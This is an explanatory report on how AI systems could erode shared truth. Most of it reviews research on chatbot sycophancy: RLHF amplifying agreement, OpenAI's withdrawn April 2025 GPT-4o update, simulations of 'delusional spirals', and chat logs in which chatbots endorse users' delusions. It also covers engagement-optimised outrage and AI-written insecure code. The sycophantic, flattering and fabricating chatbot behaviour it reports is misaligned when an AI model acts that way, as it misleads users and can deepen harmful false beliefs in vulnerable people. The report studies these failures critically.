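# How AI systems could degrade shared truth: agreeable chatbots, engagement-driven outrage and insecure software

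## What shared truth is, and three ways AI could damage it

A society shares a truth when its members accept the same fact, know that the others accept it, and can check it by means they all recognise. Examples are the winner of the last election in a working democracy and the balance of a bank account, which the customer, the bank and a court can all look up. Researchers discuss shared truth under names such as "shared reality", "consensus reality" and "epistemic security" ("epistemic" means "relating to knowledge"). Many of them now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) could damage it. Three kinds of system raise this concern: chatbots that tell users what they want to hear, systems that companies train to hold attention, and AI tools that write software.

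A fact is commonly accepted if people in the group believe it. Common knowledge is stricter in its technical sense, which requires that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In everyday speech, as the writer Yascha Mounk notes, we might use the term more loosely and call it common knowledge that Shakespeare wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Tunisia before the Arab Spring shows the difference between common acceptance and common knowledge. According to the political scientist Henry Farrell and the security technologist Bruce Schneier in *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018), the government required everyone to support the regime in public, so citizens who detested their rulers could not tell how many others did too. Facebook let them find out, and when an incident sparked a protest they quickly organised mass demonstrations, even though their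 opinion of the regime may have changed very little.

In *Learning From The Enemies Of Freedom*, the philosopher Faik Kurtulmuş draws on censorship in China to argue that free expression helps people build the common knowledge they need to act together, but does so fully only where they also have reliable and trusted public sources of information. That points to the remaining condition, a common means of checking, which is a procedure or source that people accept even when they distrust each other. Rival parties have one when their observers watch the same ballots being counted. Without it, people agree only out of habit and have no way to settle the first serious dispute that arises.

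### Agreement without truth, and truth without agreement

Two imaginary towns, Alder and Birch, get their water from wells. Alder's water contains arsenic, but everyone there believes it is safe and knows that their neighbours believe it too. They all trust the test kit at the town hall, which cannot detect arsenic.

In Birch the water is just as bad, but the residents are better informed. One knows about the arsenic, another knows which well it comes from, and a third knows what a filter would cost. Their beliefs are nearly all correct, but each relies on a source the others consider corrupt, so nobody accepts what anyone else reports.

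Neither town has a shared truth about its water. Alder suffers from *shared error*, a false belief that the whole group holds. Its residents can act together, but they will go on drinking the water. Birch suffers from *fragmentation*, the loss of any body of facts that its members accept together. Its residents know, between them, everything they need to fix the water, but they don't agree on the facts, so they cannot pass a vote to pay for the filter.

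The two failures need different treatment. A better test kit would solve Alder's problem but do little for Birch, where most residents would reject the new source, as they do each existing one. Birch could end its fragmentation by agreeing to believe a single authority, but the whole town would then share that authority's mistakes, and Birch would risk becoming like Alder. The failures can also occur together. A country may split into camps that cannot talk to each other, with the members of each camp sharing the same mistakes, as in Alder.

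Writers on AI describe both. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of epistemic "monocultures", in which AI agents that gather information in similar ways make a society's knowledge more uniform, so a flaw in their shared method would affect everyone. It also describes a "verification crisis", in which people no longer know how to settle competing claims, which is Birch's problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) emphasizes fragmentation, caused by systems that choose content for each person and, increasingly, create it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes the comment that markets, democracies and international law cannot function without a consensus reality.

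That claim has a limit, because democracies also need disagreement. Farrell and Schneier separate *common political knowledge*, which people in a society broadly agree on, from *contested political knowledge*, on which they differ. People disagree about how to set taxes and how large a role the state should play in the economy, and democracies benefit because rival parties have to come up with better answers. This works only if people agree that their votes count, and agree on how elections run, who the parties are and what they stand for. Autocrats, by contrast, want everyone to know who rules, and they benefit when nobody can tell how much support an opposition might have.

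The same flood of false stories can therefore stabilize an autocracy and destabilize a democracy. In Russia, it protects the rulers by leaving citizens unsure which parties and voices are genuine. In the United States, it turns common knowledge into contested knowledge, for example about who won an election or whether a census is accurate. In *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy*, the academic paper behind their essay, Farrell and Schneier (2018) treat a whole political system as an information system with its own points of attack, much as a security engineer would treat a computer network. On their account, a shared truth has to cover only the rules of the argument and the identity of those arguing.

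### Epistemic security, and the concern in 2026

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines an epistemically secure society as one that reliably averts threats to the ways it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information. The definition concerns these processes more than any particular belief. GFMD, a media-development network, similarly distinguishes information integrity, which is about the quality of content, from epistemic security, which is about the stability of the system through which a society knows things. Alder's town hall shows why both matter, since its system is stable but produces a false result.

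Two years before ChatGPT appeared, Seger and colleagues identified four threats that do not depend on chatbots. It has become easier for hostile or careless people to disrupt decisions. There is more information than people can attend to, so those who publish it sacrifice some truth to attract notice. Insular communities form quickly and reject whatever challenges them. The technologies that produce and carry information also make it harder to judge which sources deserve trust. AI enters a system that already had these weaknesses, so it is hard to say how much of any later damage is due to AI.

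Measuring the damage is hard too. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) proposes several measures, including how long a community takes to agree on whether a piece of media is authentic and how much effort people must spend to authenticate a claim. Both would show that Birch is in trouble. But quick agreement is good only when people reach the right answer, so the first measure could miss the damage in Alder, where people agree at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends looking at whether people can still coordinate and respond to a crisis, rather than only counting synthetic content. It also notes that AI can improve access to information.

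The fullest official statement of the concern came on 1 July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of forty experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, gave one section of its *Preliminary Report* the heading "Artificial intelligence can erode the shared reality". The section defines three consequences for public institutions:

- *Epistemic erosion* is the gradual weakening of a society's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood.
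- The *liar's dividend* is the advantage that a dishonest person gains from the mere existence of deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video), because real evidence becomes easier to deny.
- *Synthetic consensus* is AI-generated content that simulates broad public agreement where none exists.

The liar's dividend damages the common means of checking, and synthetic consensus damages common knowledge by giving people a false picture of what others think.

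*Fractured reality* (Orben, 2026), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a "fracturing of perceived realities" and faults platforms for putting engagement ahead of accuracy. The AI100 study, for which Stanford University convenes a panel every five years, concluded in November 2026 that AI has ended the century-old assumption that photographs and recordings are inherently trustworthy evidence. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists this among the study's twelve main findings. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) concludes from it that recognising a voice is no longer enough to know who is speaking.

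Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the UN report explains neither how the panel secures its independence from states and industry nor where its members disagree. The report's passages on elections support the second objection. The section on shared reality states that deepfakes have heavily influenced elections in documented cases, but a later page notes that some experts dispute the link between recent examples and AI-enabled interference. The report is good evidence that a large scientific body takes the danger seriously, but studies of each mechanism are needed to judge whether the danger is as large as the heading suggests.

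### How the systems work

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that predicts text. Developers have the model predict each next word in an enormous body of writing (strictly, each next "token", a word or part of one) and adjust its internal numbers so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text fluently, but not necessarily accurately. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that fluent text is easier to produce than factual text, and that users often take a confident tone as a sign of reliability. When a model presents a false statement as fact, researchers call it a *hallucination*.

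Developers add *preference training* because text prediction alone does not make a helpful assistant. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns from these choices to give every answer a score, r. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means about 73 per cent. The developers then adjust the chatbot to favour high-scoring answers. The score reflects what people liked, so accuracy counts only as far as the raters recognise and reward it, and they may also reward other things. UNU's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, an essay on a United Nations University website, describes how users rate validation highly, so training on their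 ratings makes models more validating. The resulting habit of agreeing with or flattering the user regardless of the evidence is called *sycophancy*.

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees, and in what order. A typical one collects some candidates, predicts how likely the user is to click, reply or share, multiplies each prediction by a weight the company has chosen, and sorts by the total. This is called *engagement-based ranking*, where engagement means users' measured activity. In an invented example, a reply counts ten times as much as a like. A post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20. A post with a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 5 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.04 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.54, so it ranks higher. The score doesn't take account of whether a post is true unless the company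 designs it to. Personal ranking also reduces common knowledge, because people scrolling through personal feeds don't have the rough idea of what everyone else has just seen that viewers of a national news broadcast have.

A software *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner did not permit, often because the program fails to check its input. The UN report gives examples that AI models found in 2026. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let a distant attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. A model also used publicly known flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to build a working method for turning an ordinary user account into one with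 full control. A crash makes records temporarily unavailable, but full control is worse for shared truth because an intruder can change the records and leave the system looking normal. A vulnerability does no harm until somebody exploits it, and an AI model that finds one can help the owner repair it as well as help an attacker.

### Three arguments

Each of the three worries rests on a chain of claims, and a chain can fail at any link. The argument about agreeable chatbots leads mainly to shared error:

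1. Preference training gives chatbots a tendency to agree with their users, whether or not the users are right.
2. People who hear a chatbot agree with a false belief become more confident of it.
3. Very many people consult a small number of similar models, so the same errors receive support in many separate conversations.
4. When these people meet, each takes the others' confidence for independent evidence, and the group stops looking for its mistake.

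If all four claims hold, groups could keep false beliefs that ordinary correction no longer changes. This could affect many people, since over a billion use conversational AI every week, according to the UN panel. If different groups receive support for different errors, their beliefs will also move further apart.

Fragmentation is the main conclusion of the argument about outrage:

1. Companies that live on attention have reason to train AI systems, both those that rank content and those that write it, to maximise engagement.
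2. Material that provokes moral anger at another group draws more engagement than calmer material.
3. A system with that training will therefore supply more outrage, even if nobody at the company asked for it.
4. People who meet their opponents mostly through such material come to distrust them, and reject facts that come from sources on the other side.

Engagement-driven outrage can damage shared truth even if every post is true, because it changes what people believe about each other and leaves fewer sources that both sides accept.

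The argument about insecure software concerns the means of checking directly:

1. Public facts such as vote totals, bank balances and emergency warnings depend on software that stores them and announces them.
2. AI writes a growing share of the world's code, and some of what it writes contains vulnerabilities that reviewers miss.
3. Attackers can use such vulnerabilities to alter the records, block access to them, or put out false announcements through hijacked official channels.
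4. People who cannot rely on the record, or who merely suspect that someone has tampered with it, have no common way to settle what happened.

On the second claim, the UN report puts the share of new code that AI developers reportedly generate with AI at 75 per cent, though these are the companies most likely to use it heavily. The last claim has been the subject of crisis exercises. Tech Policy Press' *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* opens with an imagined case from workshops that the think tank Demos held with a security centre at the Alan Turing Institute. A financial panic starts and nobody knows why. False reports and deepfakes spread online, the telephone lines are down, and customers cannot reach their bank records to check whether they still have their money. By the end of the day, the national financial system is close to collapse.

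## Sycophancy, and how it can lead a rational person to a false belief

Users are often right, and a chatbot should then say so, so the argument about agreeable chatbots needs a precise definition of agreeing too readily. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which the chatbot endorses what users claim, want or think of themselves when the situation calls for correcting or resisting them.

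### Sycophancy and its neighbours

Four invented exchanges show what counts as sycophancy and what doesn't. A resident of Alder, the town with arsenic in its wells, tells a sycophantic chatbot that her water must be safe because it is clear. The chatbot replies that clear water is a very good sign and that she is right to trust it. But when a neighbour asks the same chatbot whether arsenic makes water cloudy, without offering an opinion, it correctly answers no.

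Sycophancy differs from hallucination, persuasion and politeness. A chatbot can hallucinate even when the user has expressed no opinion, as when the resident asks which laboratory in the county tests for arsenic and it gives her the address of one that does not exist. Persuasion pushes everyone towards a conclusion that somebody chose in advance. A chatbot on a filter company's website tells every visitor to buy a filter, whether they arrived worried or carefree, while a sycophantic chatbot would reinforce whichever attitude the visitor already had. Politeness is a matter of tone. A polite chatbot tells the resident that her assumption is natural, then explains that arsenic has no colour, taste or smell and that only a laboratory test can settle the question.

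The same reply can belong to more than one category, for example when a chatbot invents a study to support what the user already thinks. A practical test for sycophancy is to ask the question with and without the user's opinion and see whether the answer changes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, build this comparison into their definition. They take a set of messages that state or imply a false belief, and measure a chatbot's sycophancy as the average probability that its reply endorses that belief. They exclude mistakes that the chatbot makes even when the user gives no hint of an opinion.

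The early evidence came mostly from researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, but when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions after a challenge like this. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by as much as 27 per cent. The assistants also praised arguments more if the user claimed to like them. When a user attributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, they analysed it as hers, although they could identify the real poet when asked directly. These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the tests.

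A chatbot can also be sycophantic by leaving a user's error uncorrected, even if it never says "you are right". Bhattacharjee and colleagues grade replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and two of the steps, omission and implicit validation, cover such replies. They also identify the opposite fault, in which a chatbot challenges a user who is correct.

### From raters' choices to an agreeable chatbot

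The usual explanation of sycophancy starts with the raters, because preference training passes their tastes on to the chatbot. But the evidence that raters favour agreeable answers is weaker than people often assume.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public collection in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful one. Of 23 features, agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of the workers' choice, though no single feature shifted the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. The workers rewarded truthfulness too. The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and wrote three kinds of reply to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive endorsement of the error. To make the test severe, they picked each endorsement as the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used in training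 Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45 per cent of the time. People without internet access also preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often people preferred the more agreeable answer in three collections of human choices. In the collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where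 the user was right. When users made invalid claims about morals and relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against it. Some raters therefore reward flattery on some subjects, but raters do not generally do so, and the result depends a good deal on who they are and what the developers ask them to judge.

Shapira and colleagues point out that only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach a reward model to favour one over the other. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer in 55 per cent of such comparisons. Under the usual formula linking scores to choices, the reward model will score agreement higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2 points. The strength of raters' preferences matters as well as how often agreement wins. If raters favoured agreement 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten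 but rejected it 95 to 5 in the tenth, the average score difference would be about −0.11, and the reward model would favour correction.

Training a chatbot towards high scores can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong tendency to agree. In the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the chatbot's new probability of giving an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β measures how hard the developers push towards high scores. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a chatbot endorses some false belief 30 per cent of the time before this training, and answers that endorse it score 0.2 points higher. The formula raises that share to 34 per cent at β = 1, 54 per cent at β = 5 and 76 per cent at β = 10, although the raters' preference stays the same. If the chatbot had endorsed the belief only 1 per cent of the time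 before training, the share would still be under 3 per cent at β = 5, so a model that rarely makes the error to begin with has some protection. Real answers vary in score, and when β is high, a few agreeable answers with exceptionally high scores can outweigh all the others.

To find out how often reward models favour agreement with the user, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to a first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidate replies grew, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where the reward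 favoured agreement and rarer on the others.

Preference training therefore amplifies whatever the reward favours, and on most of these prompts it favoured the truth. That fits the mixed results of Sharma and colleagues. They found that some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, but that using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds out of three. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when the reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

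Shapira and colleagues also show that the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy is a penalty on answers that endorse a false belief. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.2 points, just enough to cancel the raters' lean. This result is still theoretical, and to apply it developers would need a reliable way to detect such endorsements, including implied ones.

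Replacing human raters with AI judges does not automatically prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, it wrote that the judge should reward answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user has the facts wrong. The researchers then trained a small model with instructions that emphasised each of 20 values, and again with instructions that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time when trained towards the values and 36.9 per cent when trained towards their opposites. Training had widened the gap from 0.3 points after ten steps, but it was still small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble. When they picked 20 values at random,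 some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Shapira and colleagues suspect that people favor agreement most when rating answers to their own questions, since someone who holds a misconception will tend to like answers that repeat it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect such ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI gave these ratings a bigger part in training and had to withdraw the resulting model within days.

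The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from the same week, blamed the company's focus on short-term feedback and reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

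OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

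OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released it, which it later called the wrong decision. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted OpenAI's own published specification, which has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to block a launch over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

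This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. But users in the trial liked the sycophantic version, so a company that measures success by users' approval can make its product less truthful and see that measure improve.

OpenAI also noticed that a chatbot's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested this on 14 models, with invented users. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent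 of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 per cent where the writers seemed open to it.

### A model of a rational user

News reports describe people who became certain of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots, and one support group, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 cases. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who is not gullible, to test whether gullibility explains these cases. She is an ideal Bayesian, which means she changes her beliefs by exactly the amount that probability theory prescribes for the evidence she thinks she has. They use *delusional spiral* to mean growing confidence in a false belief over a conversation, not a psychiatric diagnosis.

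The conversation concerns a single fact, H, which is either 0 or 1. In the researchers' example, H = 1 means that vaccines are safe and H = 0 that they are dangerous. The truth is always H = 1, and the user starts at 50 per cent. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random according to her current belief. If she is 70 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70 per cent chance of saying so.
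2. The bot privately draws two data points, comparable to the day's headlines about vaccines. Because vaccines are in fact safe, each headline has a 3/5 chance of being reassuring and a 2/5 chance of being alarming. If they were dangerous, the chances would be the other way round.
3. The bot reports one headline. With probability π (the Greek letter pi, here the bot's rate of sycophancy) it gives whichever report will most increase the user's belief in the opinion she has just stated, and it may invent that report. Otherwise it picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it truthfully.
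4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule. In the basic version she is naive, meaning that she assumes the bot always picks at random and tells the truth.

The bot is not trying to convince her of either answer. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted how many users had what they called a catastrophic spiral, meaning that at some point the user became at least 99 per cent confident of the falsehood.

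They then tried two remedies. One is a factual bot that never invents anything and, when it replies sycophantically, picks the true headline that best suits the user's opinion. It corresponds to a chatbot that looks up and cites real sources but is still trained to please. The other is an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic bot works and suspects she may be talking to one. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then revises her estimates of both H and π in each round.

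| Bot | User | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| May fabricate | Naive | Very rare at π = 0, significantly more common from π = 0.1, and half of all conversations at π = 1 |
| Factual | Naive | Fewer than with fabrication, but still rising with π, significantly from π = 0.1 |
| May fabricate | Informed | Far fewer; significantly above the π = 0 level from π = 0.1 to 0.5, and falling from π = 0.6 up |
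| Factual | Informed | Fewer than for naive users, but rising with π, significantly from π = 0.2 |

At π = 1, the bot echoes whatever the user says, so she gets no information about vaccines from it. She becomes certain of one answer or the other depending on which opinion she happened to voice first. Each is equally likely, so the rate is one half.

False information alone could produce some of these spirals, so the researchers also simulated a bot that fabricates at random, regardless of the user's opinion. Naive users sometimes spiraled with this bot too, but less often than with the sycophantic bot at every value of π above zero. This is because a random falsehood may mislead the user in one round, but the bot's next reply does not build on her mistake.

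Informed users do better against a very sycophantic bot because constant agreement is easy to notice. A user who notices it discounts what the bot tells her and stays close to 50 per cent. She avoids the false belief but learns almost nothing about vaccines. A moderately sycophantic bot is more dangerous to her because it is useful often enough to earn some trust. Chandra and colleagues compare her to a judge who knows that the prosecutor selects evidence to win convictions, but who can still end up convicting more often because of that selection.

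### Working through the numbers

Under the paper's parameters, an alarming headline is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5). Each one the naive user hears therefore multiplies her odds on danger by 1.5, and each reassuring headline divides them by 1.5, so her belief depends on the number of alarming headlines minus the number of reassuring ones. If she starts from even odds, one alarming headline raises her belief that vaccines are dangerous to 60 per cent, two raise it to 69 and three to 77. Eleven leave her just short of 99 per cent, and the twelfth takes her past it, at odds of about 130 to 1.

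Only 40 per cent of an impartial bot's messages are alarming, so her belief tends to move towards the truth. Even in an endless conversation, the chance that alarming messages ever outnumber the others by twelve is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8 per cent.

A factual sycophant can do much more without lying. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it needs only one of the two headlines to be alarming. Both are reassuring with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so it can truthfully report an alarming headline in the other 64 per cent of rounds. An impartial bot would report one in 40 per cent of rounds. When the user says that vaccines are safe, the factual sycophant reports an alarming headline only if both are alarming, which happens in 16 per cent of rounds.

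Let q be her confidence in the falsehood. At π = 1, the chance that the next message supports it is 0.64q + 0.16(1 − q) = 0.16 + 0.48q. At q = 0.5 this equals 0.40, the same as for an impartial bot, so at first she still tends to move towards the truth. But when q is above about 0.71, the chance is more than one half, and the average message pushes her further into error. She passes that point once she has received three more alarming messages than reassuring ones. If the conversation never ended, she would have about a 15 per cent chance of reaching 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood. The rate over 100 rounds must be lower, but the comparable figure for the impartial bot was 0.8 per cent.

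Similar arithmetic shows why informed users find it harder to recognise the factual bot as sycophantic. At π = 1, a fabricating bot always agrees with the user, while a factual one contradicts her in 36 per cent of rounds when she states the falsehood and 16 per cent when she states the truth, so it looks much more like an honest source. Chandra and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation for their finding that the factual sycophant caused more spirals than the fabricating one among informed users.

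Probability theory also limits how often informed users can be misled. A user who starts at even odds and understands the bot correctly can reach 99 per cent confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the values of π that she considered possible. Even a low risk to each person can affect many people, and Chandra and colleagues cite a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is still a million people.

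### How much depends on the assumptions

The most important assumption is that the simulated user has no source of information except the bot. If she also saw one outside headline per round, not selected to please her, and gave it the same weight as what the bot tells her, the turning point for the factual sycophant at π = 1 would rise from 71 to about 92 per cent confidence. With two outside headlines per round, the turning point disappears, and she tends to move towards the truth however wrong she is. A fabricating bot is much harder to offset. Once she is nearly certain of the falsehood, she would need five outside headlines per round just to stop her confidence from growing. Ordinary checking could therefore achieve more than the paper's two remedies suggest, particularly against a bot that sticks to facts.

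But the outside sources have to be independent. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites earlier research finding that people often search for evidence in words that already contain their conclusion, such as "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects". Checking one agreeable chatbot against another may help just as little. The people in the news reports had often withdrawn from friends and family, so their situation was closer to the one in the model.

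The danger does not depend on H being binary, which matters because few real questions have only two possible answers. Batista and Griffiths analyse a Bayesian user with any number of hypotheses, whose chatbot makes up examples to fit whichever one she proposes. They prove that the average belief across many such users does not move, while each individual grows more certain. If 100 people each gave a 30 per cent chance to the same false hypothesis, after long enough conversations about 30 of them would be nearly sure of it and the rest nearly sure of something else. A survey that tracked only the average would show no change. In an experiment, 557 people tried to discover a number rule with a chatbot's help, and the results supported the prediction that confidence would rise without any progress towards the truth.

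How people talk to chatbots could strengthen or weaken the effect. The simulated user sometimes states the opinion she thinks less likely, which can lead even a sycophantic chatbot to tell her the truth. If she always stated the opinion she favoured, the factual sycophant's turning point would fall from 71 to 50 per cent. But people often ask neutral questions, which give a chatbot no opinion to agree with unless it can infer one from a profile.

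Nobody knows the true value of π. Chandra and colleagues use a rough range of 50 to 70 per cent, based on measurements of leading models by Fanous and colleagues in 2025. Batista and Griffiths report from the same study that models behaved sycophantically in 58.2 per cent of cases but abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7 per cent. The 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately with between 0.2 and 47.9 per cent of messages when they had no profile of the user. These studies measure different things, and none measures π exactly, but they suggest that it varies widely between models. The simulation shows that even low rates of sycophancy can cause spirals, but not how many spirals today's chatbots cause.

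The assumption that the user believes the bot is impartial is realistic for some people but not others. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some participants who noticed a chatbot's flattery became sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose cases became well known, came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

Chandra and colleagues also describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how much resistance we can expect from real people. That claim is too strong for the naive user, who reasons perfectly but from a false premise about the bot. A stubborn person would resist better than the naive user because she draws weaker conclusions from each message than she should. If each message multiplied her odds by 1.2 instead of 1.5, she would need 26 net messages to pass 99 per cent, not 12. Someone who treated every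 reply as two independent pieces of evidence would need only six.

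## What agreeable chatbots do to people's beliefs

Researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers into a delusion, so the evidence about real people comes from transcripts of conversations that have already gone badly and from milder experiments. The transcripts make agreeable chatbots look dangerous, but the experiments are harder to interpret. In several of them, agreement made people surer that they were right. But in the experiment that covered the widest range of decisions, a chatbot that mostly took people's side still moved them away from their first opinion.

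### Transcripts of severe cases

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had experienced delusions while using them. Some belonged to the Human Line Project support group, and others came through the researchers' media contacts. All chose to donate their chat logs to a study of harm. The sample can show how a severe case develops but not how often one occurs, and it includes nobody who had the same kind of conversation without being harmed. At least ten of the 19 mainly used GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

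The researchers used a language model to flag messages that endorsed a delusion, meaning that they expressed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. It flagged 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' messages and 15.3 per cent of the users'. Many users believed that the chatbot was sentient, or that they had made it so. Many also held mystical pseudoscientific theories, often with the chatbot's encouragement. The labels are rough. When the model flagged a user's message, the most common verdict among three human raters matched the label only 67 per cent of the time.

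Mehta and colleagues then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of a later one. They distinguished four pathways, because each party can influence both its own messages and the other's. The table converts their averages into odds. Its last column counts only messages from the party being influenced.

| Pathway | Average increase in the odds of a delusional message | How long a raised influence tended to last |
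|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to its own later messages | About 3 times | 17 messages |
| User to their own later messages | About 1.5 times | 10 messages |
| Chatbot to user | About 1.5 times | 9 messages |
| User to chatbot | About 1.3 times | 4 messages |

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but half of that effect disappeared in less than one turn. The effect of the chatbot's own delusional messages on its later ones took two and a half turns to halve, so new messages arrived before the influence of the old ones had faded, and their combined influence grew. This suggests that people tend to start delusions, which the chatbot then tends to keep going.

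A likely reason is that a chatbot writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, including its own earlier messages. If it has told a user that her theory will change physics, a reply that fits the conversation will treat the theory as important, even if she has begun to doubt it. The chatbot is sticking to its own earlier claims rather than her current opinion, so this isn't quite sycophancy. The problem is awkward to fix because developers usually want a chatbot to be consistent. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one.

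They also checked whether the chatbots influenced users or only echoed them. A statistical model that allowed influence in both directions fitted the messages much better than one in which the chatbot had no effect on the user. If the chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next, beyond what the user's own history predicts, that is evidence of influence, but not proof, because something else may drive both. For example, a conversation about a mystical theory may produce delusional messages from both sides until the subject changes, regardless of who is influencing whom.

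### What clinicians claim

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) is named after a psychiatric phenomenon in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Dohnány and colleagues propose that something similar can happen between a user and a chatbot. The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it, and the user comes back with a stronger version, which shapes the next reply. Two of the authors work in British mental health clinics, where they have seen similar dynamics in people with emerging psychosis or mania.

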